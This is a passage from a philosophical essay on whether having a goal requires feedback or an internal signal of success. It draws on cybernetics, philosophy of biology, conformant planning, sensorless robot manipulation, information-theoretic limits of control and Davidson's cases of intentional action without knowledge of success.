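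Another argument that goals need feedback comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), which starts from the theory that living things continually produce themselves. Di Paolo argued that self-production alone gives an organism only an all-or-nothing standard, since it is either still producing itself or dead. For things to go better or worse while it is alive, the organism has to detect whether it is drifting towards the limits of survival and act to reverse the drift.

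This argument goes deeper than the engineering one because it treats the signal as part of what makes anything matter to a system. But it is about survival, and many goals aren't. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder was not trying to stay within the limits of its own survival. The argument would also be hard to extend to a torpedo, which has an error signal but can only hit its target by destroying itself.

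Nahas draws a related lesson from Hans Jonas and other continental philosophers who criticised cybernetics. They thought that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that a machine's purposes belong to the people who make or use it. If so, feedback isn't enough to give a system a goal, but it could still be necessary, which is all that premises 2 and 3 imply.

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello treats feedback as essential to agency. On his account, an agent has a goal, perceives its situation, compares the two and decides what to do. More complex animals have further levels of control that supervise this process. The account is useful for comparing lizards with apes, but it can't settle whether goals require feedback, because it builds feedback into the idea of an agent.

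### Signals that stand in for the outcome

Living things often can't measure the outcome that matters. Food can take hours to cross the gut wall and reach the tissues that need it. An animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. In mammals, several hormones and the stretching of the stomach and small intestine help stop a meal long before then.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, use the word "marker" for a physical feature that indicates something an organism may need to act on. Their main example is blood clotting. Cells called platelets start a clot when a blood vessel is damaged, but they have no receptors for injury. They respond instead to a repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries reliably expose. If platelets meet this sequence on a fatty plaque in an artery where there is no injury, they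 may mistakenly start a clot that blocks the artery.

The stretched stomach is a completion test that measures a stand-in for nourishment. The collagen sequence shows that a clot is needed, not whether the clot is working, so it isn't a signal of success. Something must also stop the clotting. Hill and colleagues think this is unlikely to involve feedback on how well the clotting has worked, though nobody has ruled that out.

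They count clotting as goal-directed because it can go right or wrong (it can happen too late, for example, or in the wrong place), even though nothing in it checks whether the bleeding has stopped. If they are right, this counts against premise 2. But they explicitly separate being goal-directed from having a goal, and offer an account only of the first. Someone who holds premise 2 could therefore accept their account and say that clotting has a function but no goal.

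Markers can change with experience. The worm *C. elegans* uses smell to find the bacteria it eats, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that have fed on them can learn to avoid the smell. The bad result changes later behaviour, but it can't correct the approach that led to it.

A bird builds its nest before there are any eggs in it, so it can't use the survival of its chicks to guide the building. Hill and colleagues argue that if the bird corrects mistakes, it must do so by an internal standard for nests. This seems right, but a bird that followed a fixed routine wouldn't need to correct anything, and researchers have considered whether simple rules are enough. In zebra finches, the males bring most of the material and the females rearrange it, but nobody has yet tested whether the females do this to meet such a standard.

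Birdsong provides better evidence. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating their fathers, and practise thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. These neurons were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song, although nobody was rewarding the bird. This activity is an internal signal of success, and it also seems to be a training signal that still operates while the bird acts. But it tracks likeness to the father's song, and a male could sing a perfect copy without attracting a mate.

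### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor was one of the first to attack the 1943 paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he pointed out that the 1943 paper's definition of behaviour, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, would include a still object with other things moving around it. He also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as what happens when the effects of an object's behaviour indirectly act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. That arguably describes a car that meets more air resistance as it speeds up, even though nobody thinks the car has the goal of reaching its top speed.

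His most damaging objections, which Nahas summarises, were to the idea that a goal is an object that sends out signals. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, which didn't exist and so couldn't guide anyone. A growing organism develops towards an adult form that doesn't exist yet. Even the torpedo doesn't really fit, because its goal is the destruction of the ship, and the signals come from a ship that is still afloat.

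In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that their critic emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. They defended the comparison between people and machines with an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver.

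They also denied that a machine's purpose must be the one its designer intended, since a weapon might pursue victims nobody had in mind. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a machine's purposes are only those of its designer. If the designer wanted the weapon to chase soldiers and it reliably chases civilians, the designer's intentions are a poor guide to what it will do next.

But Rosenblueth and Wiener now also conceded that passive objects, such as a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel, can behave purposefully. A compass needle swings back to north when disturbed, but nothing in it compares its direction with north. If it has a purpose, then purposes don't require an error signal. This is a strange position for the founders of the feedback view, and their followers mostly tightened the conditions for purpose instead.

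Taylor went on to explain purpose in terms of desires and beliefs. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. On this kind of account, a person has a purpose if they act because they want something and believe the action will bring it about, whether or not any feedback follows.

The missing Grail is less of a problem if the signal comes from a comparison inside the system. *Teleology* (Tugby 2024) attributes this reply to the philosopher Frederick Adams, who argued in 1979 that a feedback system works from a representation of its target. In a thermostat, the position of the dial could be that representation. A knight can compare every cup he finds with his idea of the Grail, and the mismatch will keep him searching.

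Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, since it has nothing like a mind. That may matter less than it seems to, because the heater needs a setting to compare with a measured temperature, and the comparison works the same way whether or not the setting is a representation.

### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of biology in the 1940s and 1950s tried to define goal-directed behaviour without using words like "goal" or "purpose". They relied on two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within a certain range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented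 the outcome without those changes. A falcon is plastic with respect to catching prey because it can start from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey does.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a more formal version. He described a system in some state G by variables for the states of its parts. Some changes to a single variable would take the system out of G if the other variables stayed the same. The system is directed at G if the other parts respond to such changes in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. For example, a body at 37 degrees might be producing 100 units of heat and losing the same amount. If a cold wind raises the loss to 130 units, the body will cool unless its muscles produce another 30 by shivering. On this account, a system is more goal-directed if it can cope with a wider range of changes.

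A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and a pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel excluded such cases from goal-directed systems by requiring the variables to be independent. In a steam engine, the arms of a device called a governor spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, so it takes a special arrangement to link the two. The forces on the marble are not independent in this way, because the laws of motion fix them all together.

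Another way to exclude the marble is to require negative feedback. This condition appeals to philosophers mainly because it separates goal-directed systems from others roughly where most people want, using a mechanism that anyone can look for. *Teleology* treats the two conditions as complementary and also mentions the option of accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree.

However, a system can also be persistent without feedback. By Tugby's definition, the feedforward heater is persistent with respect to a room temperature of 20 degrees, as long as the disturbances are changes in the weather. Persistence therefore doesn't show that a system has an internal signal of success.

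### Goals that are never reached

A definition based on plastic and persistent behaviour works well for systems that succeed, but less well for systems that rarely or never achieve their goals. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat never catches a mouse, so nobody can observe it doing so by different routes. Crouching is also as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse, so the behaviour doesn't show which goal the cat has.

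The natural repair is to say that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it by persisting. Tugby thinks this is the best way to define goals in terms of behaviour, but finds it unstable, for reasons familiar from philosophers' attempts to define properties such as fragility.

Suppose that as soon as a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat then wouldn't catch the mouse, although that was its goal while it crouched. One solution is to require that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same for long enough. This excludes the salmon case, because the salmon changes what the cat wants.

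But some failures don't change the animal's properties. A bird of prey disoriented by unusual shadows may try to kill its victims but regularly only wound them. Under the definition, its goal is then to wound. An animal can also have too many goals under the definition. The cat at the mousehole isn't crouching there for cream, even though it would pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared.

Adding "if there were no obstacles" doesn't help much. Nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivial. And if the definition excludes only cases in which the cat's goal changes, it uses the idea of a goal, which it was supposed to explain.

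Tugby suspects that the cat would chase a mouse because catching one is its goal, not the reverse. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real disposition that complex systems can have even if they never display it. He doesn't claim to have proved that every repair must fail, and he admits that his suggestion may not work well for goals that are impossible to achieve.

Premise 2 is also a claim about what would happen, so these cases bear on it directly. Tugby mentions a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. The man isn't persistent, but premise 2 requires only that his behaviour would change if he were failing, and giving up is a change. The bird of prey is a harder case. If it kept striking in exactly the same way no matter how often it only wounded its victims, premise 2 would imply that it wasn't trying to kill them.

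Anyone who still thinks it was trying to kill them must be relying on something other than how it responds to failure, such as what it wants or what it represents. Scheffler's cat supports the same conclusion. Something inside the cat presumably makes it true that the cat is waiting for a mouse, but this could be an image of a mouse or a particular kind of hunger rather than a signal of how the hunt is going.

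### What an error signal leaves out

A system can fail even with a good error signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots it. The light then pushes it back harder, so it overshoots by more, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. They compared the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

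Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose a machine measures its error at each step and corrects by k times that amount, so that the new error is (1 − k) times the old one. Starting 10 units from the target, the errors are:

| Size of correction | Successive errors |
|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| k = 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| k = 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

In the last row, the machine measures its error correctly every time and always moves in the right direction. Its behaviour also changes whenever it is failing, as premise 2 requires. But its corrections are too large, and no single measurement can reveal this. The machine would have to store earlier errors and detect that they were growing.

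An error signal is also only as accurate as the sensor it relies on. If a car's speed sensor reads 5 miles per hour too high, cruise control set to 65 will hold the car at 60 and measure an error of zero, just as it would with an accurate sensor and the car at 65.

An error signal also doesn't identify the cause of a problem. With the window open on a 0-degree day, the feedback heater measures a gap of about 3.6 degrees. It would measure the same gap with the window shut and an outside temperature of about minus 16. It responds to both by giving more heat, although in the first case shutting the window would be far better. To discover that, a system has to compare methods, and the gap between two temperatures contains no information about a method that nobody has tried.

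## Plans carried out without looking

According to premise 2, behaviour directed at an outcome would change if it were failing. According to premise 3, such a change requires something inside the system to register how things are going. Systems that observe nothing while they act are a hard test for both premises, because nothing that happens after their first movement can affect what they do next. Many are easy to dismiss, such as the heater with no sensor, which warms its room correctly only in the right weather. But some fixed sequences of actions reach the same outcome from every starting point, and can undo the effects of a disturbance.

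### One sequence for every starting point

Planning researchers call the search for such sequences conformant planning. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) defines the task as finding a sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal from every possible initial state, even when the actions have uncertain effects. In the well-known puzzle it uses as an example, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet defuses it. Dunking can clog the toilet, which has to be clear at the end, and flushing clears it. Nobody knows which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is already clogged, so there are four possible starting states. The solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second and flush again. This works from all four states without anyone needing to know which dunk was useless.

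To find a plan like this, a program can keep track of every state the world might be in. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) describes the standard method. The set of possible states is called a "belief state", and each action turns one belief state into another. The program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial belief state to one in which every possible state satisfies the goal. This is harder than ordinary planning, partly because there are so many belief states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and the number of sets of those states has more than 300,000 digits.

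A much smaller example is enough to show how a blind plan can work. A machine has to deliver a part in orientation 1, but the part may arrive in any of four orientations, numbered 0 to 3. The machine has no sensors and only two actions:

- Action a turns the part one step, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 0.
- Action b moves a part from orientation 0 to orientation 1, and does nothing to a part in any other orientation. (Imagine a lever that catches on a corner of the part only when the corner is in its way.)

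The machine always performs the sequence b aaa b aaa b:

| Start | After b | After aaa | After b | After aaa | After b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each b reduces the number of possible orientations, while the turns leave it unchanged. The first b leaves 1, 2 and 3. Three turns change these to 0, 1 and 2, so the next b merges 0 with 1. Three more turns change the remaining two to 0 and 1, and the last b merges them.

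This machine is plastic with respect to orientation 1, because it reaches that orientation from four starting points by different routes. It has no error signal or completion test. Its only changing internal state is its place in the sequence. In a normal run, that place shows how far the machine has got, but it would be the same if the lever had jammed.

The shortest sequence that works has nine steps. *Adversarial Synchronization* (Lipin and Volkov, 2026) describes the family of machines to which this one belongs, which the mathematician Jan Černý devised. He proved that the member with n states needs (n − 1)² steps, which is 9 for four states and 9,801 for a hundred. He also conjectured that no machine with n states needs more, provided that some sequence brings all its states together. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) lists this conjecture as open.

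Most machines are much easier to reset than Černý's. Suppose a machine has n states and two actions, and each action leads from every state to a randomly chosen state. When n is large, a resetting sequence almost certainly exists. According to Szykuła, the length of the shortest one almost always grows no faster than √n × log n, and experiments with up to 10,000 states suggest that it grows like √n. A machine with a hundred times as many states would then need a sequence only about ten times as long. Real machines aren't random, but these results suggest that plasticity without sensors isn't rare.

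### Trays, grippers and fences

Engineers have built machines that work like this. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) dropped flat objects into a tray in random orientations and had a robot arm tilt the tray. As the tray tilts, an object slides into walls, along them and into corners, and some tilts reduce the number of orientations it could be in. A program with a simple model of sliding searched for a series of tilts that would leave only one possible orientation. Such a series exists for some objects but not for others, and Erdmann and Mason report that "sometimes the programs work". The method's main weakness is that a plan is certain to succeed only if the model of sliding is right, and the robot cannot detect when the model is wrong.

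Ken Goldberg showed in 1993 that a gripper with two parallel jaws can orient any flat part with straight edges without sensors, up to symmetry in its outline, by squeezing it at a suitable sequence of angles. *Orienting Deformable Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, by Kristek and Shell, extended the approach to soft parts, which an ordinary squeezing plan could damage. Their plans use the way a part bends to help remove uncertainty about its orientation.

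Some designs don't even have a sequence of actions. *Planning robotic manipulation strategies for workpieces that slide* (Peshkin and Sanderson, 1988) describes a program that designs a series of fixed fences across a conveyor belt, so that parts turn as they slide along them. The program has to search for an arrangement that is certain to work, but once someone has bolted the fences in place, the only thing left to do is run the belt.

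### A knock in the middle of a cycle

Suppose the four-state machine repeats its nine steps for ever. A part that starts in orientation 1 turns through the others during each cycle and ends back at 1. If somebody knocks it out of place, the next undisturbed cycle will return it to 1, because the sequence works from every starting point. For example, a part knocked to 0 just after the first step is at 2 when that cycle ends and back at 1 by the end of the next, 17 steps after the knock. The machine's output is the same as it would have been without the knock.

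It is unclear whether this counts as persistence, which requires compensating changes. The machine makes none, and would go through the same motions if it were empty. But the part moves differently after a knock, because action b shifts it in some orientations and not in others. Erdmann and Mason observe that sensorless plans perform conditional actions "using mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". Action b has the same effect as a rule to move the part if it is at 0, but the shapes of the part and the lever determine whether the condition holds.

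If the machine and the part count as a single system, that system does make compensating changes. But the part's orientation is then a state inside the system that varies with how close the system is to the outcome, so Premise 3 is true of the system only trivially. A marble and its bowl would satisfy it too, because the marble's height varies with its distance from the bottom.

A defender of premise 3 might therefore require a separate state that represents the outcome, as a thermometer reading represents temperature. The machine and the part have no such state, yet they recover from a knock. So premise 3 either excludes almost nothing or is false, at least for anyone who accepts that the recovery is a change in behaviour in response to failure. The defender could instead draw the boundary around the machine alone. Then its behaviour never changes, and premise 2 implies that it isn't directed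 at anything.

Lipin and Volkov show how limited this recovery is with a game in which an opponent adds an action, either a or b, after each of the machine's actions. On Černý's machines with three or more states, the opponent can prevent a reset forever. With four orientations, the opponent can do this by imagining two copies of the part that started in different orientations, and playing a if they are at 0 and 1, and b otherwise. This keeps the copies in different orientations and never leaves them at 0 and 1, the only pair that the machine could merge. No blind sequence is then guaranteed to reach orientation 1.

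A machine that could see the part would beat this opponent by playing action a when the part was at 2 or 3, and action b when it was at 0 or 1. From 2, for example, it turns the part to 3. If the opponent plays b, the part stays at 3, so the machine turns it to 0, and either of the opponent's actions then moves it to 1. Whatever the opponent does, the part is at 1 after at most three of the machine's actions. Persistence requires recovery only from some range of disturbances, so the blind machine may still count as persistent, but its range is much smaller.

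### The sequence, the machine and the planner

Something must explain why the machine delivers parts in orientation 1 and not another. The sequence alone can't, because its result depends on what each letter makes the machine do. On a machine whose lever moved parts from 2 to 3, the same nine letters would leave every part at 3. The machine alone can't explain it either, because it would run any sequence someone gave it. With two more turns at the end, it would deliver parts at 3 just as reliably.

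The planner is a better candidate for having a goal. A program that searches for a sequence starts from a description of the wanted orientation, and a different description would produce a different sequence. Similarly, where a gun points depends on the person holding it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that the gun has a purpose of its own. The machine is a slightly better candidate than the gun, because running this sequence always brings the part to the same place. But a belt with fences across it does the same, and if the belt has a goal, it is hard to deny one to a bowl that holds a marble.

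Placing the goal in the planner also reintroduces an internal signal of success, because the program has to test whether a sequence leaves orientation 1 as the only possibility. The program runs this completion test on imagined parts before any real part has moved.

A robot that made its own plan and then carried it out without checking the results would be a harder case for premise 2. If the lever jammed at the second step, the robot would carry on with the other seven. Premise 2 implies that the robot was never trying to orient the part, even though it chose all nine steps to do that. This seems wrong. Premise 2 would also rule out much of what AI researchers have called planning towards a goal because, as *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) points out, nothing monitors the plan while an agent carries it out in the classical version of the problem.

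The robot does fit the looser claim that a goal needs a signal at some time. It had one while it was planning.

### How much a controller can do blind

Some tasks are impossible without looking, and information theory helps to explain which. Uncertainty about a system's state, called entropy, can be measured in bits. Four equally likely orientations amount to 2 bits, two amount to 1 bit, and a known orientation to 0. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much entropy any controller can remove:

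entropy removed ≤ the most that blind control can remove + the information gathered by sensors

So each bit of information from a sensor is worth at most one bit of extra control.

The four-state machine gathers no information, so any reduction in uncertainty has to come from the first term. If all four starting orientations are equally likely, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.5 after the first b, to about 0.8 after the second and to 0 after the third. The turns don't change it. Blind control can remove all 2 bits because b sends both 0 and 1 to the same state.

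But a blind controller can't reduce uncertainty about a coin that it can only flip or leave alone, because neither action merges the two states. If the coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, it still is after a flip, so the controller removes 0 bits of uncertainty however long it continues. Choosing at random doesn't help, and would increase the uncertainty if the coin was already more likely to show heads. A controller with a sensor can flip the coin only if it shows tails. The sensor provides 1 bit of information and the controller removes 1 bit of uncertainty, which is the most the limit allows.

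A security robot in *Answer Set Planning* (2022) has the same problem as the controller of the coin. The robot has to make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window isn't open, but not whether it is locked or merely closed. Flipping the lock would only swap these two possibilities. A conformant plan can include only actions that are possible in every state that might be the actual one, so it can't include pushing the window, which is impossible if the window is locked. No plan therefore works without looking, but the robot can solve the problem by checking the window once.

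The difficulty comes entirely from what the actions do. Suppose that pushing a locked window and flipping the lock of an open one had no effect. The robot could then push the window up, flip the lock, push the window down and flip the lock again. A closed but unlocked window would open, stay open, close and lock. A locked window would stay locked, unlock, stay closed and lock again. In both cases the window is closed and unlocked after the push down, so the robot can lock it without looking.

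Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the first term of the limit as the best that blind control could do from any initial uncertainty, not just the actual one. The four-state part shows why. Suppose the machine has time for only one b, with up to two turns before it. If all four orientations are equally likely, the machine can remove at most half a bit blind. Now add a sensor that detects only whether the part is in 0 or 1, or in 2 or 3, which is 1 bit of information. If the part is in 0 or 1, b brings it to 1. If it is in 2 or 3, two turns and then b do the same. The machine now removes all 2 bits, more than the 1.5 we get by adding the sensor's 1 bit to the half bit removed blind. The limit still holds because b can remove a whole bit when the only possibilities are 0 and 1, and the sensor lets the machine create that situation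 every time.

When every available action spreads the possibilities out, a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a chaotic system, in which small differences grow at every step. If they double each time, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step to keep the uncertainty constant.

But entropy measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, not whether they are the right ones. Touchette and Lloyd consider a sensor that sometimes misreads the coin. The controller removes only about 0.5 bits if the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and none if it is wrong half the time. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller again removes a full bit, because the coin always ends up showing tails.

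The information in the limit is also about the state before the controller acts. The controller that looks at the coin, flips it and never looks again reaches the limit, but it wouldn't find out if the coin had stuck to the table. Even when a controller has to look before acting, the mathematics doesn't require anything to register the result.

### Errors and causes

A controller can regulate an outcome using no information from the outcome itself. Conant and Ashby distinguish this kind of regulation, by cause, from regulation by error. Suppose a coin starts on heads, and every second a child either turns it over or doesn't, ringing a bell whenever they do. One machine monitors the coin and flips it back when it shows tails. A second machine has no view of the coin but flips it whenever the bell rings, at the same moment as the child, so the two flips cancel out. If the child turns the coin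 half the time, each machine receives 1 bit a second, but only the second prevents the coin from ever showing tails.

The second machine has no signal of success. If the coin had started on tails, the machine would have kept it there just as reliably. Premise 2 therefore implies that this machine isn't directed at heads, despite its perfect record, while the other machine is, even though it keeps letting the coin show tails. A defender of the premise can accept this implication and point out that the perfect record depends on how the coin started.

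The endless nine-step loop relies on actions that remove any difference in the part's orientation, so it doesn't need to detect the knock or the new orientation. It is slower than using either kind of sensor, and it works only where such actions exist.

### A goose and some monkeys

Animals also make some movements that are only partly guided by feedback. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described a famous case in 1938. When a greylag goose on her nest sees an egg outside it, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill behind the egg and rolls it back towards her. She also moves her bill from side to side to stop the egg from slipping away. Lorenz and Tinbergen found that if they removed the egg after she had started, she continued to draw her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but the sideways movements stopped. They also stopped when the goose was rolling a wooden cylinder, which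 rolled straight without them.

So the goose uses touch to steer the egg but not to decide whether to keep pulling. Her behaviour does change when the pull fails, because she stops steering, but this doesn't help her get the egg back. Premise 2 was presumably meant to require a change that makes success more likely or at least ends the attempt, and the pull includes neither. As with the snake, a defender of the premise could judge the whole episode instead of the single pull, since the goose can look again once she has settled and reach for an egg that is still outside.

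The neuroscientists Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi tested blind movement more directly in the late 1970s. They trained monkeys to point a forearm at a light and hold it there for about a second to earn a reward. They strapped the forearm to a support that pivoted at the elbow, and the monkeys couldn't see their arm. In some trials, a motor pushed the arm to a new position just before the monkey began to move. Polit and Bizzi then cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the arm to the spinal cord, and repeated the tests. The monkeys still pointed accurately, even after a push that they couldn't feel.

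Polit and Bizzi's explanation was that muscles behave somewhat like springs. In a simplified version, one muscle pulls the elbow towards an angle of 0 degrees and another pulls it towards 120. If they are equally stiff, the arm comes to rest at 60 degrees. If the second is twice as stiff as the first, the arm comes to rest at (1 × 0 + 2 × 120) ÷ 3 = 80 degrees. It stops there whether it starts at 30 degrees or 100, so the brain only has to set the right balance of stiffness.

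On this account, the arm resembles a marble in a bowl, except that the brain moves the bottom of the bowl for each target. It is easier to attribute the goal to the brain's choice of setting than to the movement that follows, much as it was easier to attribute a goal to the planner than to the machine.

When the experimenters changed the position of the arm relative to the body, monkeys with normal sensation adjusted, but those without sensation pointed to the wrong place because their old settings no longer matched the targets. The monkeys without sensation still had some information, since they could see the light and earned rewards for correct attempts. They felt nothing from the arm during the movement, but they did well as long as the posture stayed the same.

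### Walking to a rhythm

Walking looks like a task that needs constant feedback, since a walker can fall over at any time. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried to do without it. They moved each joint of a robot according to a wave:

desired angle = amplitude × sin(phase + shift) + offset

The phase advances at one speed while a leg swings forward and at another while it pushes back. The formula does not depend on what the robot is doing, so a program could calculate every desired angle in advance. A search algorithm chose the amplitudes, shifts and other numbers by trying many combinations and keeping those that scored well over a whole run. These scores were a training signal, which the robot no longer had when it walked.

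Raffin and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies and compared it with several algorithms that learn to respond to sensors. On a swimming body, it scored 356, against 240 for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the best of these algorithms overall. It did much worse than SAC on the other four. On a running body called HalfCheetah, for example, it scored 2,400 to SAC's 10,538.

The order was reversed on a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat:

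| Method | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, with sensors | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Open-loop waves | 0.55 | 0.36 |

This result shows that a robot can walk forward at a reasonable speed without anything in its program registering whether it is moving forward. It doesn't show that robots walk better without sensors, because SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulation, and Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual techniques for preventing this.

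The robot does have error signals, but only for its joints. A separate controller at each joint measures the joint's angle and corrects it towards the desired one. Raffin and colleagues treat these controllers as part of the robot's environment. If the robot were lying on its back, its legs could still follow the waves closely, and all of these errors would be small.

Sensor faults that severely impaired SAC had no effect on the open-loop method, but random pushes reduced its performance. The rhythm of the legs and the springs in the joints can absorb some disturbances, but Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover from a fall, and they recommend combining it with feedback.

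### Robots that look between actions

Many recent robots alternate between looking and acting blind. A program trained on human demonstrations takes in camera images, predicts a series of movements called a chunk, and carries out some of them before it looks again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, note that leading systems act blind for as long as half a second to a second. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that looking more often lets a robot respond sooner, but requires more computation and creates more joins between separately predicted chunks.

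These robots often do better when they look less frequently, even in simulations where computing time doesn't matter. Zeng and colleagues argue that the main reason is a lack of memory. Most of the programs use only the last one or two images, while the people they imitate remember what they have been doing. For example, a person may pause before inserting a table leg. A robot that copies the pause has no record of how long it has been waiting, so each time it looks, it may wait a little longer. Zeng and colleagues saw robots line up a table leg again and again without ever inserting it. When a robot makes a long series of movements without looking, it gets past the point where it would have got stuck.

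They tested this explanation on four simulated tasks by replacing the human demonstrators with programs whose actions depended only on what the robot could also observe. The best policy in all four tasks was then to look again after every action. When they made the program for the table-leg task pause and make repeated adjustments as a human would, acting for longer without looking became useful again.

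They also gave the robots more memory. In two real tasks, a two-armed robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle and slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. These are the success rates over 20 attempts:

| Task and memory | Looks every 2 actions | Every 4 actions | Every 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
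| Paper, 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper, 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |

The robots did best when they looked least often if they used two images, and when they looked most often if they used eight. With only twenty attempts, the uncertainty ranges for 75 and 90 per cent overlap, but Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in all four simulated tasks. More memory wasn't always better, since success with frequent looks fell to 75 per cent in both real tasks when the robots used twelve images.

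The robots with short memories are an awkward case for premise 2. When they look often, they respond to every change in the scene, but they can repeat a failing movement until time runs out. They succeed more when they look less often, even though they then respond to fewer changes. To detect that an attempt is making no progress, a system needs a record of the attempt as well as a view of the current scene.

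How often a robot should look also depends on the stage of the task. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes a method that varies how long the robot acts without looking. The robot goes longer between looks while its arm moves through open space towards a cube, and looks more often while grasping the cube or putting it down.

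## Acting on purpose without knowing whether one succeeds

People are the clearest examples of things that have goals. If a person can pursue a goal without a certain kind of signal, then having a goal doesn't require that kind of signal. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) gives two cases of people who act on purpose without knowing whether they are succeeding.

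### Ten copies and a will

In Davidson's first case, a man writes on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them. Each copy is fainter than the one above, and he presses hard because he wants ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether it is working, and he isn't confident that it is. In an earlier version, "all he knows is that he is trying". Davidson argues that if all ten copies turn out legible, the man made them intentionally.

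The copier can feel how hard he is pressing, but he can't tell from that whether the copies are legible. If the last carbon were upside down, the pen would feel the same and he would keep writing the same way. Premise 2 of the argument that goals need a signal requires goal-directed behaviour to change when it is failing, so it implies that he isn't aiming at ten copies. But making ten copies is his only reason to press so hard, and he would press more lightly if he wanted only two.

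A defender of the premise can point out that most copiers look through the stack afterwards and redo any faint sheets. In the second case, the man cannot check the result. He writes a will to provide for his children and remains in doubt until he dies about whether it will. According to Davidson, if the will does provide for them, then he, like the copier, acted intentionally in doing so.

The testator can check that he and the witnesses have signed the will, which is a completion test for the document. He can't have a completion test or an error signal for his children's welfare after his death, because he won't be alive to observe it. He could have a success estimate, which might fall if he learned that one of his children gambled, but he can never compare that estimate with what happens.

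Davidson expected some sceptics to deny that a man writing his will can already be providing for his children if their welfare depends on events that haven't happened yet. In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer describes a more general form of this worry, that while anyone is acting there is not yet a fact about whether they will succeed. Even if that is right, the man is still writing the will *in order to* provide for his children, and that is enough for him to have the goal.

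### Whether he is only trying

Another way to defend premise 2 is to say that the copier has a more modest goal. Perhaps he intends only to try to make ten copies, or only to press hard, and he can tell whether he is doing that.

Davidson thinks this misdescribes him, and that it is more natural to say he is trying, and intends, to make ten copies. The philosopher Paul Grice had imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then admits that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said something weaker, such as that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. Davidson replied that if intentions had to match what people expect to happen, the man would also have to mention everything else that might stop him, which nobody could do.

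Reasons for intending to do something also differ from reasons for expecting it to happen. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to take in some sail because she doesn't want the boat to capsize. The squall and the danger are reasons to do this, but in themselves they aren't evidence that she will manage it.

### The driver who does nothing

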